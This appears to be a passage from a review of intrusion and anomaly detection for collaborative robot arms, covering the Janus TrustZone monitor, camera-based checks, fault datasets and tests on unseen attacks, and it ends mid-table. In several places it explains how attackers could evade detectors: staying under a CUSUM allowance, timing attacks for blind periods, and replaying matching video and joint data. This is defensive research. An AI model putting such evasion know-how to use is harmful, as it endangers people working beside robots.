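A camera can check a robot's position without relying on the robot's controller. In *Janus*, Longari, Jannone and colleagues instead put their monitor on the same chip as the software it checks. In many robot controllers, a high-level computer works out where each joint should be at each moment, and a low-level controller adjusts the motors to get it there. Janus protects against an intruder who has taken over the low-level controller's software.

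It uses TrustZone, a feature of Arm processors that divides the chip into a "secure world" and a "normal world". The hardware prevents software in the normal world from reading or changing the secure world's memory and devices. The robot's ordinary control program runs in the normal world, and the monitor runs in the secure world.

The controller starts in the secure world, assigns memory and sensors to each side, sets a timer, and then hands over to the control program. When the timer runs out, the processor suspends that program and runs the monitor. The control program cannot cancel the timer or delay the check. If the monitor detects an attack, it stops the motors, and the robot stays off until someone restarts it.

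The position and current sensors connect directly to the secure world, which passes their readings on to the control program. An intruder in the control program can therefore falsify that program's copy of a joint angle but not the monitor's.

This arrangement also requires the monitor to be genuine. *From bits to atoms*, a 2026 survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, describes the usual safeguard, secure boot, in which unchangeable code checks the first piece of software before running it, and each piece then checks the next. Longari and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have found vulnerabilities in systems built on TrustZone, but attribute them to software errors rather than the hardware design.

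### What the monitor compares

The monitor compares the torque that the motors use with the torque that a model of the arm says they should need to follow the high-level computer's targets. If the targets call for 20 Nm at a joint and the motor delivers 26 Nm, the unexplained torque is 6 Nm. The residual $r$ follows the unexplained torque $\tau_K$ according to

$$\dot{r} = K\,(\tau_K - r)$$

where a larger $K$ makes it respond faster. Engineers already use this calculation to detect collisions, so a person bumping into the arm could also trigger the monitor. Stopping would be the right response in that case, but hand guiding could look like an attack too.

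This comparison needs the targets, although they aren't a separate term in the paper's formula for the residual. If the monitor only checked that the arm's movement matched the torque its motors delivered, a hijacked controller could send the arm anywhere without creating a residual, because the movement would still match the torque.

### Fourteen attacks on a simulated arm

Longari and colleagues tested Janus on a simulated arm with two joints and two links. Each link was 1 m long and weighed 50 kg. The arm followed a straight line, a triangle, a square and an S-shape, taking 10 s for each. They simulated 14 attacks on each path, for a total of 56.

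They also tried three versions of the score: the plain residual, a smoothed residual, and a cumulative score that adds up the squared residual over the movement. The cumulative score detected the attack in 50 of 56 combinations, compared with 47 for the plain residual and 46 for the smoothed one. The table gives the results for the cumulative score.

| What the attack changed | Detected | Detection delay | Largest deviation, including misses |
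|---|---|---|---|
| Settings of the control program | 13 of 16 | 0.09–9.38 s | 44 mm |
| Random noise added to joint readings | 8 of 8 | 0.01–0.04 s | 2 mm |
| Fixed error added to joint readings | 8 of 8 | 0.02–0.03 s | 1 mm |
| Slowly growing error in joint readings | 5 of 8 | 0.07–2.35 s | 281 mm |
| Random noise added to the output | 8 of 8 | 0.08–0.83 s | 5 mm |
| Motor torque held constant | 8 of 8 | 0.13–0.39 s | 52 mm |

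Sudden changes were easy to catch. A false offset of 0.25 radians (14°) moved the arm by only about 1 mm before the alarm. Constant torque took longer to catch, at 0.39 s, which is a long time near people. In the earlier worked example, a person and robot approaching each other at 2.6 m/s would close about 1 m in that time.

The slowly growing errors are the hardest to detect, as they were for the detectors in the previous section. Longari and colleagues argue that slow attacks pose a limited threat of physical damage. The deviation of 281 mm built up over a 10 s movement, so a person with room to step back would probably have time to do so, but someone whose hand was between the arm and a fixture might not.

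Longari and colleagues chose the thresholds so that the four paths without an attack would cause no false alarms, and none occurred. The thresholds also rise during the movement, and the one for the plain residual is 50 times higher after 10 s than at the start. At least one attack must have begun near the start of its 10 s run, because the alarm came 9.38 s after the attack began. If the others did too, they all began when the monitor was most sensitive, and an attack that began later might go undetected for longer.

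Longari and colleagues compared a real robot's motor torques with simulated ones, but they did not attack a physical arm. The residuals were at most about a thousandth of the thresholds, so the researchers expect modelling errors to cause few false alarms. If the residuals stay this small for other movements and loads, lower thresholds might catch some of the slow attacks.

### The computing cost

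On a real development board with a TrustZone chip, each check took 1.408 ms. Switching between the two worlds took only 0.012 ms of this, and the detection calculation took the rest. Checking every 10 ms, as in the simulation, would use about 14% of the processor's time. Checking every 3 ms, the interval of the simulated arm in the previous section, would use nearly half. A robot with a faster control cycle could run the check less often, but would then detect attacks later. The calculation covered only two joints, while most cobots have six or seven.

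In *TAT*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues report lower overhead for a newer system that produces evidence of whether an arm followed its intended path. It combines a record of events in the robot's program with measurements of the arm's joints. On an open-source arm, it added at most 0.14% to execution time and 2.30% to memory use.

### When the sensor itself is wrong

Janus depends on correct sensor readings. In the tests with false joint readings, the intruder changed the readings inside the control program, while the monitor still received the true ones. If the encoder itself reports a false angle, both the control program and the monitor receive it. The arm then moves to the wrong place, as in the previous section, but the monitor registers the joint as correctly positioned.

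Motor current might expose some of these errors, because the torque needed to hold an arm up depends on its angle. For a single link like those in the simulation, a 10° error near the horizontal changes the torque needed against gravity by less than 4 Nm out of 245 Nm, while the same error near the vertical changes it by about 43 Nm. Longari and colleagues did not test such attacks.

Janus also accepts the high-level computer's targets without checking whether they are safe. If a spoofed scanner reports that nobody is nearby, that computer may order full speed, and the monitor will confirm that the arm is following the order. ViSTR-GP has the same limitation, since the camera and encoder readings would match even if the arm were moving correctly towards a person whom the scanner had missed.

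### A camera in a shared assembly task

The camera check closest to everyday cobot work comes from "Detecting Anomalous Robot Motion in Collaborative Robotic Manufacturing Systems". The research team used an external camera to track a robot while it shared an assembly task with a person. Yuhao Zhong put part of the data online in 2024 as *Collaborative robot true trajectories and pose estimations*.

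The software uses markers instead of a silhouette. Markers are visual patterns whose position and angle a camera can estimate. Affordable cameras give rough measurements, so the method adds a long short-term memory network, a recurrent neural network that carries information from earlier readings to later ones. Finally, a control chart, a tool from factory quality control, tracks the residual over time and raises an alarm when it crosses set limits.

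According to the abstract, the method detected several kinds of abnormal movement at an early stage, including deviations it had not seen before. The abstract gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate or delay. It suggests using the distance the robot has strayed by the time of the alarm to help determine a safe working distance. For example, if an arm can stray 5 cm before the alarm, the protective distance should include those 5 cm as well as the distance the arm travels while stopping.

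### What has to remain trustworthy

| | ViSTR-GP | Janus | Camera with markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can detect false data from | Encoders, controller or network | Low-level control program | Robot's controller and internal sensors |
| Must trust | Camera, its calibration, its data link and the computer that compares the data | Encoders, current sensors, high-level targets and the secure world | Camera, markers, their data link and the computer that compares the data |
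| Tested on | One real arm repeating one task | Simulated arm; timing on a real chip | Real robot sharing a task with a person |

The camera checks cover more kinds of false joint data because they don't depend on the encoders. Janus needs no extra hardware where the controller already has a suitable chip, and people can't block it as they can a camera's view. It also works on a new task without retraining, because it calculates the expected torque from the current targets.

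People also complicate ViSTR-GP because its expected gap depends on the frame number within a fixed cycle. A cobot that slows down whenever someone approaches will fall behind that cycle, and the detector will judge its silhouette against the gap expected for a different pose. Matching the expected gap to the arm's pose instead of the time might solve this, but Aftabi and colleagues tested only the fixed cycle.

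### Blocking or deceiving the camera

An attacker can interfere with a camera too, but blocking it unnoticed is hard. If the arm disappears from the picture, the software can treat this as a fault and stop the robot. Blocking the camera therefore lets the attacker interrupt the robot's work but not move the arm in secret.

In a shared cell, however, workers will often lean between the camera and the arm. Aftabi and colleagues say that severe obstruction requires marking the arm again and recalibrating. If the robot stops whenever the view is blocked, it loses working time. If it carries on without the camera, an attacker can time the attack for one of those moments. Recalibrating during an attack could also lead the system to learn false joint readings as normal.

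Deceiving the camera takes more work, because the false video has to match the false joint readings frame by frame. This is easier when the robot's task is repetitive, because an intruder could record the video and joint readings from one normal cycle and replay them together, and the two would match. Aftabi and colleagues rule this out by assuming that nobody can tamper with the camera. That assumption is reasonable if the video travels over its own cable to a separate computer, but not if one password gives access to both streams.

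Other physical evidence would make a matching forgery harder. *Fingerprinting Movements of Industrial Robots for Replay Attack Detection* (Pu, He and colleagues, 2022) used a robot's power consumption. *Real-time Anomaly Detection for Industrial Robotic Arms using Edge Computing* (Kayan, Heartfield and colleagues) used an external motion sensor instead of the robot's built-in ones. Aftabi and colleagues suggest adding motor current to the camera. Each extra source is another signal for the attacker to forge, but it can also fail or disagree with the others when there is no attack.

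Using a camera together with a protected monitor such as Janus would catch some attacks that either would miss alone. The camera could expose false encoder readings that Janus accepts, and Janus would keep working when someone blocked the camera. An attacker could still wait until the camera was blocked and then falsify the encoder readings, so the robot would need to slow down or stop whenever it lost the camera's view for more than a moment.

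## Tests on real robot arms, where faults often stand in for attacks

Researchers usually test anomaly detectors on real robot arms by causing faults rather than staging attacks. They knock the arm, move a workpiece or leave out a screw, then count how often the detector raises an alarm. Some of the results look excellent, but whether they apply to sensor spoofing depends on how closely the faults resemble attacks.

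### What the public test data contain

For years, most researchers tested their detectors on private recordings, so nobody else could repeat the experiments. *The voraus-AD Dataset for Anomaly Detection* (2023) describes this problem and provides 1,367 normal recordings of a cobot picking up a randomly placed can, along with recordings of anomalies.

Two newer collections cover more tasks. *MAIA* (2026) introduced 2,852 recordings of tasks such as inserting, pressing and wiping, with camera images, joint data and forces. Of these, 1,817 contain at least one anomaly. *RoboVAD* (2026) has 1,078 filmed episodes and defines an anomaly as an observable departure from the intended interaction between the robot, the objects and their surroundings, so a false sensor reading counts as an anomaly only if it visibly changes what the robot does.

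A few datasets include people. For *Multimodal Anomaly Detection for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), six participants each handed a cup to a robot 12 times and got it back. The 72 recordings include 17 unstaged failures, such as dropped cups, collisions and an extra person appearing in the scene. *RoHuCAD* consists of two eight-minute recordings of three workers assembling electronics with a cobot and a mobile robot.

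None of these datasets appears to contain spoofed readings. The closest is a simulation by Ma, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *A Time-series Data Generation Tool for Risk Assessment of Robotic Applications*. A seven-joint arm drilled or welded near two simulated hands while the software falsified the position readings of one joint. The software chose the joint, size, starting time and duration of each fault at random. It recorded a safety violation whenever the tool came within 0.2 m of the centre of a hand.

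In 100 runs with a constant offset, 2,494 samples violated that distance. In another 100 runs with random noise, none did, because the arm waited while the planning software usually couldn't find a path until the noise stopped. Each set of runs had about 26,900 samples with false joint readings. Half of a detector's score on these data could therefore come from catching noise that endangered nobody.

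No dataset discussed here combines spoofed position, proximity and force readings with people working beside a real robot.

### 600 normal runs and 80 disturbed runs

For *An Experimental Comparison of Anomaly Detection Methods for Collaborative Robot Manipulators* (2023), Graabaek, Ancker and colleagues recorded a cobot picking up objects and putting them down elsewhere. The arm did this 600 times normally and 80 times with an external disturbance. The dataset's Zenodo record (2022) identifies the arm as a UR5e and lists its maker, Universal Robots, among the researchers' affiliations.

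The recordings contain joint data, force and torque readings, and the time the robot spent in each step of its program. They don't include the distance to a person, so they can't be used to test a detector of scanner spoofing.

*Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation* (Grambow, Fenner and colleagues, 2025) cites the study by Graabaek and colleagues for several kinds of anomaly, including knocks from an operator, nearby objects in the way and slipping grasps. Graabaek and colleagues produced these accidents themselves and evaluated the detectors on them.

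In *Positional Health Assessment of Collaborative Robots based on Long Short-Term Memory Auto-Encoder*, Hasan, Webb and colleagues (2023) trained the detectors only on normal runs and chose methods light enough for a robot's own limited hardware. Of the five methods they name, k-nearest neighbours scores a reading by its distance from the most similar normal readings, and the local outlier factor also accounts for how tightly those normal readings cluster. The other three are neural networks, two of which use long short-term memory to process readings in sequence.

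Graabaek and colleagues report that several methods performed well and that information about the program's structure improved the detection of some anomalies. For example, a 10 N push may be normal while the robot presses a part into place but suspicious while it moves through empty space.

The detectors generally did worse when the program contained branches that rarely ran, when the robot touched its surroundings, or when its path varied randomly. All three are likely when a robot works near people. For example, a cobot may enter a rarely used branch because a worker interrupted it, touch the worker's hand during a handover, and then return by a different path.

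### The area under the ROC curve

A detector's results depend on its threshold, which makes detectors hard to compare. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of anomalous samples that raise an alarm against the share of normal samples that do, for every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUROC) summarises it in one number, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous sample has a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting as half.

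Suppose four normal samples score 1, 2, 3 and 6, and three anomalous samples score 4, 5 and 7. There are 12 ways to pair an anomalous sample with a normal one. The anomalous sample scores higher in 10 of them, so the area under the ROC curve is 10/12, or 0.83. Perfect separation gives 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

With a threshold of 3.5, this detector catches all three anomalies but also raises an alarm on one of the four normal samples. With a threshold of 6, it raises no false alarms but catches only one anomaly. The area under the ROC curve is 0.83 at either threshold because it measures how well the scores separate anomalies from normal samples. An engineer still has to find a usable threshold, often without any attack data.

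### Cabling, screwing and polishing

Grambow and colleagues tested detectors on three factory tasks for a robot arm: plugging in a cable, inserting screws and polishing castings with sandpaper. They recorded forces, torques, joint positions and speeds 500 times a second over 190 normal runs and 140 runs with a failure.

Their main detector was a variational autoencoder, which compresses its input into a probability distribution instead of a single set of values. The table gives the area under the ROC curve and the average detection delay for each failure.

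| Task | Failure | Area | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabling | Someone pushes the arm | 1.00 | 3 ms |
| Cabling | Plug rotated | 0.98 | 31 ms |
| Cabling | Workpiece moved | 0.78 | 180 ms |
| Cabling | Wrong connector | 0.98 | 53 ms |
| Cabling | Plug missing | 0.99 | 0 ms |
| Screwing | Screw missing | 0.51 | 0 ms |
| Screwing | Hole blocked | 0.95 | 39 ms |
| Screwing | Screwdriver misses the hole | 0.99 | 2 ms |
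| Screwing | Hole has no thread | 0.93 | 92 ms |
| Polishing | Someone pushes the arm | 0.94 | 182 ms |
| Polishing | Rough surface | 0.24 | 0 ms |
| Polishing | Wrong sandpaper | 0.16 | 0 ms |
| Polishing | Workpiece moved by less than 3 cm | 0.17 | 0 ms |
| Polishing | Obstacle imitating a defect | 0.82 | 6 ms |

The detector worked well for most cabling and screwing failures. In polishing, it reliably caught only the push. An area under the ROC curve of 0.16 is much worse than chance, because the normal sample scored higher than the failure sample in 84% of pairs.

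These delays make detection look better than it is. Grambow and colleagues measured them with a separate threshold for each failure, optimised on recordings of that failure, which a defender facing an unknown attack could not do. The researchers also attribute some of the zero delays to inconsistent labels, because an operator marked the start of each anomaly by hand. Chance false alarms may have shortened other delays.

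In the first row, the area for a push during cabling was 1.00, which is almost perfect. Grambow and colleagues also calculated the F1 score, which combines the share of anomalous samples detected with the share of alarms that were correct. This score depended heavily on the threshold: it was 99% with the best threshold for that failure, but 51% with thresholds based only on normal runs.

Grambow and colleagues used the same design for every task but trained a new network and set new thresholds each time, so the results don't show that a detector trained on cabling would work on screwing. More normal data did not always help. In one cabling test, the area was 0.86 with 10 normal runs and 0.78 with all 20, perhaps because the extra runs made the normal data more varied. During live operation, changes in the arm's starting pose caused false alarms.

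People's main role in these tests was to disturb the arm. Someone pushed its wrist to imitate a collision, and the detector was supposed to raise an alarm.

### Attacks on an industrial arm

In *Task Aware Intrusion Detection for Industrial Robots* (2023), Avanzi, Longari and colleagues designed their own attacks and ran them in simulation and on an ABB IRB 140, a conventional industrial arm. They aimed to detect sabotage that would cause defective products, and the robot's tasks involved no people.

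For repetitive work, their detector predicts each joint's position from its previous position and its position one cycle earlier. It retrains on the latest five cycles. The researchers, who also designed the attacks, chose that number by comparing performance.

In the first experiment, the arm repeated a 504 mm movement correctly for 120 cycles and then put the object down 1, 2 or 5 mm from the right place. The percentages in the table are shares of samples.

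| Shift | Detected in simulation | Detected on the real arm | False alarms on the real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 8% | 17% | 5.7% |
| 2 mm | 44% | 23% | 0% |
| 5 mm | 86% | 89% | 0.3% |

Avanzi and colleagues also averaged the error over whole cycles. In simulation, this caught all four attacked cycles at every shift size, with no false alarms in 115 normal cycles. On the real arm, it caught two of the four cycles with a 1 mm shift and raised false alarms in 15 of 114 normal cycles. At 5 mm, it caught all four, with two false alarms. Testing only in simulation would have overstated how reliably the detector catches a 1 mm shift.

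Another attack started with the arm moving at 200 mm/s and raised its speed by 0.1 mm/s every five cycles. Because the detector keeps retraining, it could have learned to treat the rising speed as normal. Avanzi and colleagues think it avoided this because they had fixed the length of a cycle in advance, so the faster arm gradually got out of step with the predictions. On the real arm, the first alarm came after 580 s, when the speed had risen by less than 1%. An earlier detector that checked only the arm's path had an F1 score below 0.01 (on a scale from 0 to 1) against this attack.

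In the experiment most relevant to sensor spoofing, an outside signal selected which of two circular paths the arm should follow. The attack changed the controller's logic so that the arm followed the wrong one. A neural network that received both the signal and the joint positions detected 91% of attacked samples on the real arm after a delay of 0.75 s and raised false alarms on 0.4% of normal samples.

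If the attacker had falsified the signal itself, the arm would have followed the correct path for the false signal, and the network would have found no mismatch. All the attacks in the study changed the robot's movement and left its sensor readings true, so the results don't show how the detector would perform against spoofing.

Avanzi and colleagues assume that the attacker has taken over the robot's controller, but they read the joint data from that same controller. They acknowledge that a real installation would need a separate device wired directly to the joint sensors.

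### False distances on a service robot

In *Deep Learning of Sensor Data in Cybersecurity of Robotic Systems*, Szynkiewicz, Niewiadomska-Szynkiewicz and Lis (2023) replaced the distances from a real mobile service robot's laser scanner with false readings of 9 m in one version of the attack and 1 m in another. The 9 m readings could hide anyone closer than that, but the attack is crude because most rooms contain something nearer than 9 m.

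The researchers built two autoencoders that received wheel speeds, other motion data and four distances from each scan: the nearest on the left, in the centre and on the right, plus the average. Against the 9 m attack, the first autoencoder had a detection rate of 100% and the second 56%, though it is unclear from the results table whether these are percentages of attacks or of samples. Against false movement commands, the rates were 83% for the first and 100% for the second, so neither was better against both attacks.

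The same researchers devised the attacks and built the detectors. They varied the false distances and commands but did not include the presence of people as a test condition. Rivera and colleagues' ten simulated scanner attacks covered a much wider range.

Researchers sometimes confuse faults with attacks when they label earlier work. In one table of their overview, Szynkiewicz and colleagues list a detector for robot-assisted feeding under "sensor spoofing", with an area under the curve of 87.1%. In another, they describe the same detector as tested on 12 abnormal behaviours. Grambow and colleagues cite the feeding study for physical knocks and blocked views. Someone reading only the first table could easily mistake the 87.1% for a result against attackers.

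### Faults do not choose their size or timing

An attacker, unlike a fault such as a loose screw, can find out how large an error the detector tolerates and stay below it. *A comprehensive approach, and a case study, for conducting attack detection experiments* (Sabaliauskaite, Ng and colleagues, 2017) includes such attacks in its tests on a small mobile robot, which used sonar to approach a wall and stop 0.3 m away. The researchers added errors to the sonar readings, multiplied the readings, and designed stealthy attacks using knowledge of the detector's settings.

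One of their detection methods, CUSUM, takes the difference between the expected and measured distance, subtracts a fixed allowance and adds the remainder to a running total. The total can't fall below zero, and an alarm sounds when it exceeds a threshold. If the allowance were 2 cm, an attacker could keep the difference at 2 cm indefinitely without adding to the total, while a faulty sonar would stay at that level only by luck.

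An attacker also has the advantage of choosing when to attack. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues switched off detection for the first 10 cm of each run to avoid false alarms, because the robot moved unpredictably as it started. An attacker could start every attack in that stretch, whereas a random fault might begin there only occasionally. The simulated faults of Ma and colleagues also began at random, but an attacker could wait until someone reached into a cobot's workspace.

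Another reason a collision is a poor substitute for an attack is that it produces a real force, which the sensors report correctly, and the detector catches the sudden change. An attacker who wants the robot to keep pushing would hide that force, so the readings would look more like a normal run. The detector's near-perfect result for pushes during cabling therefore gives little reason to expect it to catch a hidden contact.

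In Grambow and colleagues' tests, the closest comparison to an attack that hides a contact is an expected contact that never happened. The area under the curve was 0.99 for a missing plug but 0.51, no better than chance, for a missing screw. The comparison is imperfect because the contact really was absent, while an attacker would be hiding one that was taking place.

A worn joint also differs from a falsified joint reading because wear can increase friction and change the torque the motor needs. *Sensitivity of PCA and autoencoder based anomaly detection* imitated faults by placing weights on the shoulder of a UR5e, which also changes the load on the motors. A false position reading adds no friction or weight, so a detector that catches those faults may miss the false reading.

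### The case for testing on faults

People near a robot need protection from faults as well as attacks. In *CASPER*, Kayan, Heartfield and colleagues (2023) treat attacks, wear and wrong settings as three causes of the same physical anomalies. They changed the joint speeds of a real arm to represent an attack and detected the changes with a separate motion sensor. An arm that suddenly moves too fast towards someone should stop whatever the cause, and investigators can find the cause later.

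The robot used by Sabaliauskaite and colleagues, for example, sometimes drove forward and crashed when it was less than about 0.15 m from the wall, even without a fault or attack. A false sonar reading could cause the same crash. A second sonar that measured the true distance could give a warning in both cases.

Fault datasets also include normal work on a real machine, which every detector test needs. The 600 normal runs from Graabaek and colleagues can help estimate how often an attack detector raises false alarms. Unstaged failures, such as the 17 in the cup-handover recordings, include complications that researchers might not think to invent.

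A fault can be almost the same as an attack. Hasan and colleagues imitated encoder faults by changing a cobot's software to shift its coordinates by 1 mm in each direction, and later by 5 mm. An intruder with access to the software could make the same change. During the test, a person was placing parts in the workspace, which caused small deviations even before the shift.

Hasan and colleagues' autoencoder raised an alarm 252 time units after the 1 mm shift. At 100 ms per unit, that is about 25 s, although the paper gives the lag as roughly 200 ms. They tested only one run, which had two sudden shifts, and excluded gradual errors.

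Fault tests are therefore more informative when a detector fails than when it succeeds. A detector that misses a workpiece 3 cm out of place may well miss an attacker who makes a similar change deliberately. Even if a detector catches every collision, an attacker can still choose a smaller error, wait for a better moment or hide the collision from the sensors.

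## What happens when the attack was absent from training

Because no test can include every future attack, researchers can leave some attacks out of a detector's training and then measure how many of them it catches. In such tests, detectors that caught nearly all attacks of the kinds used in training have missed most attacks of some kinds that were left out.

### Three kinds of unseen attack

An attack can be unseen because its type is new, such as a replay attack on a detector developed on constant offsets. It can also be a familiar type at a new strength, or on a different robot or task. Or the attacker may have studied the detector and adapted to it, like the all-knowing attacker in Gualandi and Papadopoulos's simulation. A good result in one of these cases is weak evidence of how the detector will perform in the other two.

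The same kind of attack can be much harder to detect on a different machine. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) applied the same kinds of disturbance, each at four strengths, to data from a simulated chemical process and a real sodium test loop. All 11 detectors were trained only on normal data. With false alarms limited to at most 0.1% of normal samples, the best classical statistical detector for the simulated process flagged every sample of a false flow oscillation, while the best for the sodium loop flagged 6%.

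Detector rankings seem to change even more with the type of attack than with the machine. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, the two processes' rankings for the same disturbance typically agreed at 0.60. Rankings for two different disturbances in the same process agreed at 0.42 in the real process and 0.48 in the simulated one. So the detector that does best against offsets may be a poor choice against replays. None of Blakely's disturbances adapted to the detectors.

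### How attacks leak into a detector trained on normal data

Attacks can influence a detector even if it trains only on normal data, because training fixes only part of it. Its designers also choose a threshold, the features it uses (the quantities it calculates from the raw data) and which of several candidate models to keep. If they choose whatever catches the most attacks, those attacks no longer count as unseen.

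The robot-arm detector in *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. It compares images from a camera on the arm's wrist with 3,700 images from normal work. The researchers labelled another 692 images, 20% of which showed anomalies such as a hand blocking the view, and chose the threshold with the best F-score on them. They also retrained the feature-extraction network because the original version detected anomalies less well.

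The detector caught 82% of the anomalous images in a further set of 467. This fairly tests the detector on new images, but not necessarily on new kinds of anomaly. In one missed example, the arm collided with a door handle, and collisions were not among the anomalies listed for the threshold data. Santhanam and colleagues disclose all this, and note that normal data alone would have been enough to set a threshold.

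Holding back part of the test data doesn't show how a detector handles new kinds of attack if both parts contain the same kinds. *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) used 20% of the test set to find the threshold with the best F1 score and the other 80% to measure performance. The samples were different, but the threshold was already tuned to those kinds of attack.

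Tuning a detector on known attacks can inflate its test score, and how much depends on the detector's design. Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems*, tried 10,000 random combinations of settings for each of two detectors on data from a water-treatment test plant. MinMax, which raises an alarm when a reading leaves its normal range, had a median F1 score of 0.80 and a best of 0.82. TABOR, a more complicated detector with seven settings, had a median of only 0.15 and a best of 0.79. Someone who installed TABOR without any attacks to tune it on would probably get a score much closer to 0.15.

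Tuning on attacks from another dataset may not help either. When Wolsing and colleagues moved the ten best combinations from one dataset to another, those combinations did no better on average than random ones. *Towards Automated Self-Supervised Learning for Truly Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection*, a 2025 paper on data about linked items, calls picking a model with labelled test data "label leakage" and warns that it leads to severe overestimates.

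### Leaving out one family of network attacks

The clearest recent test of new attack types concerns network traffic, not robots. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) used a corrected version of a public dataset containing normal traffic and six families of attack. Each sample, called a flow, summarises one exchange between computers in 82 numbers, such as its duration and packet sizes.

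Zaro retrained the detector on normal traffic and five of the six attack families, then measured how much of the omitted family it caught. Zaro set the threshold using only normal traffic held out from training, allowing false alarms on 1% of that traffic. It repeated the test with each family omitted in turn, using five different random samples of the data.

Four of the detectors learned from both normal traffic and attacks. The random forest and XGBoost combine many decision trees, and the convolutional network and the transformer are neural networks. For comparison, Zaro trained two other detectors on normal traffic alone, so every attack family was missing from their training. These were an autoencoder and an isolation forest, which scores how easily a sample can be separated from the rest. The table gives the average percentage of the missing family's flows that raised an alarm.

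| Missing family | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer | Isolation forest | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overloading a server (DoS) | 98.8 | 97.9 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| The same from many machines (DDoS) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Scanning for open ports | 48.1 | 9.7 | 5.8 | 6.9 | 61.0 | 17.9 |
| Guessing passwords | 57.3 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
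| Botnet traffic | 94.0 | 20.6 | 28.5 | 17.6 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Attacks on websites | 58.8 | 8.7 | 16.3 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| **Average** | **76.2** | **40.2** | **25.8** | **22.8** | **10.5** | **4.6** |

When all six families were in the training data, the first four detectors each caught at least 99.9% of attack flows. This result is almost no help in predicting how well they would detect a family missing from training, since the random forest and the transformer both achieved it.

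All four also caught DDoS when it was missing from the training data, probably because it resembles the DoS attacks that were still there. But when DoS was left out instead, the neural networks missed about 96% of DoS flows, even though they had trained on DDoS. Similarity to a known attack can help, but it is hard to predict when.

Results varied widely between the five runs, which the averages don't show. The transformer caught 88.2% of botnet flows in one run and none in the other four. The random forest caught more than 80% of port scans in two runs but less than 26% in the other three. The runs differed only in the random sampling and the detector's random starting point, so a single run could have made either detector look much better or worse. Each run also had only 221 botnet test flows and 32 website attack test flows, so Zaro draws no conclusions about those two families.

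Zaro had originally planned to use altered versions of known attacks as stand-ins for new ones. One way of altering them was to query the detector repeatedly and keep each change that lowered the detector's score, so the test also covered an attacker who adapts. When the changes at most roughly doubled a typical feature, the first four detectors still caught between 90.9% and 99.7% of attack flows. Much larger changes cut the convolutional network's detection rate to 18.7%. Catching moderately altered attacks was therefore not evidence that a detector would catch a new family.

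Further tests supported the result. When Zaro trained on earlier traffic and tested on later traffic, the average detection rate for attack families missing from training was 69.6% for the random forest, 37.2% for XGBoost and 18.2% for the convolutional network. On a second dataset, the averages were higher (83.3%, 71.0% and 28.5%) but still well below the rates for known attacks.

The method also applies to a cobot, but these percentages do not. Normal network traffic contains many odd but harmless flows, and a detector trained only on normal traffic has to rank an attack as more unusual than nearly all of them. A robot that repeats one task produces more regular data, which may make attacks easier to detect, but its work becomes less regular near people.

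### An earlier test on a gas pipeline

Researchers in industrial control have known about this problem for some years. In *A False Sense of Security?*, Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022) tested three detectors on network packets from a miniature gas pipeline with a pressure sensor, a pump and a valve. The data contained 35 types of attack in seven categories. Unlike most of the robot detectors described earlier, all three detectors learned from attacks as well as normal packets.

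One detector caught 97.8% of attack packets with commands that changed the controller's parameters when that category was included in training, but only 2.2% when it was left out. (The paper's abstract gives the lowest rate as 3.2%.) Another detector's rate for commands that changed the state of the pump or valve fell from 90.3% to 6.3% when that category was left out. Two of the three detectors still caught almost all packets in another omitted category, because its command codes never occurred in normal work.

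False pressure readings are the closest comparison to sensor spoofing. One type of attack sent impossible or absurd values, such as 0 or 6.9 × 10³¹, and the detectors caught these even without training on that type. Another type sent values mainly within the normal range, such as 7.52, and all three detectors caught far fewer of these when that type was missing from training.

Kus and colleagues also found that leaving out one attack type at a time can make a detector look better than it is. Many of the parameter attacks came in pairs that changed the same value, so a detector trained on one of a pair could recognise the other. Detection collapsed only when the whole category was missing from training. A test should therefore also leave out attacks that closely resemble the one being tested.

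### New flaws and familiar behaviour

Tests of this kind arguably prepare detectors for the wrong problem. A zero-day attack exploits a flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about. In *Zero Day Attacks*, Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju (2026) examined 42 incidents they had collected and two public catalogues with 380 and 892 records. They concluded that the flaw is new, but what the attacker does with it is usually familiar.

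Their main example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that let attackers run their own code on other people's computers. Attackers had long sought to run code remotely, but this route, through a feature that had been in the software for more than eight years, was new. Jibunoh and colleagues therefore want researchers to put more effort into finding flaws and to be more careful about claiming that anomaly detectors catch zero-day attacks.

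The number of records makes their evidence look stronger than it is. They define a zero-day attack by its unknown flaw, and the catalogues list flaws, so every case involves a flaw almost by definition. The catalogues also can't show how often attackers invent new behaviour while using a known flaw. The distinction between new flaws and new behaviour is still useful, because a detector of false readings receives the readings, not information about the break-in that produced them.

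The argument also holds fairly well for attacks through software. Suppose an intruder uses a newly discovered flaw in a robot's controller to add 0.30 m to every scanner distance. The readings would be the same if the intruder had used a stolen password instead. A detector that catches this offset should therefore catch it however the intruder got in, and repairing the flaw won't improve a detector that misses it. Testing detectors on a modest number of patterns of altered readings could therefore cover many future break-ins.

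It carries over less well to physical attacks, which often exploit the way a sensor measures. The false force from a hidden magnet, for instance, changes as the gripper approaches, so an attack that exploits a new weakness can produce a new pattern.

A new flaw can also let an attacker defeat a detector with a known pattern if the flaw gives the attacker access to more data, such as video from a camera used to check the joint readings. So the description of a test of patterns also has to specify which sensors and data links the attacker controls.

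### A test for a cobot

The same approach could apply to a cobot with three kinds of sensor and three attack patterns, which makes nine combinations, or cells. The values below are invented for illustration.

| | Offset | Replay | Slow drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Position** | Elbow angle reads 5° too high | Joint readings from an earlier cycle | Elbow error grows by 0.5° per second |
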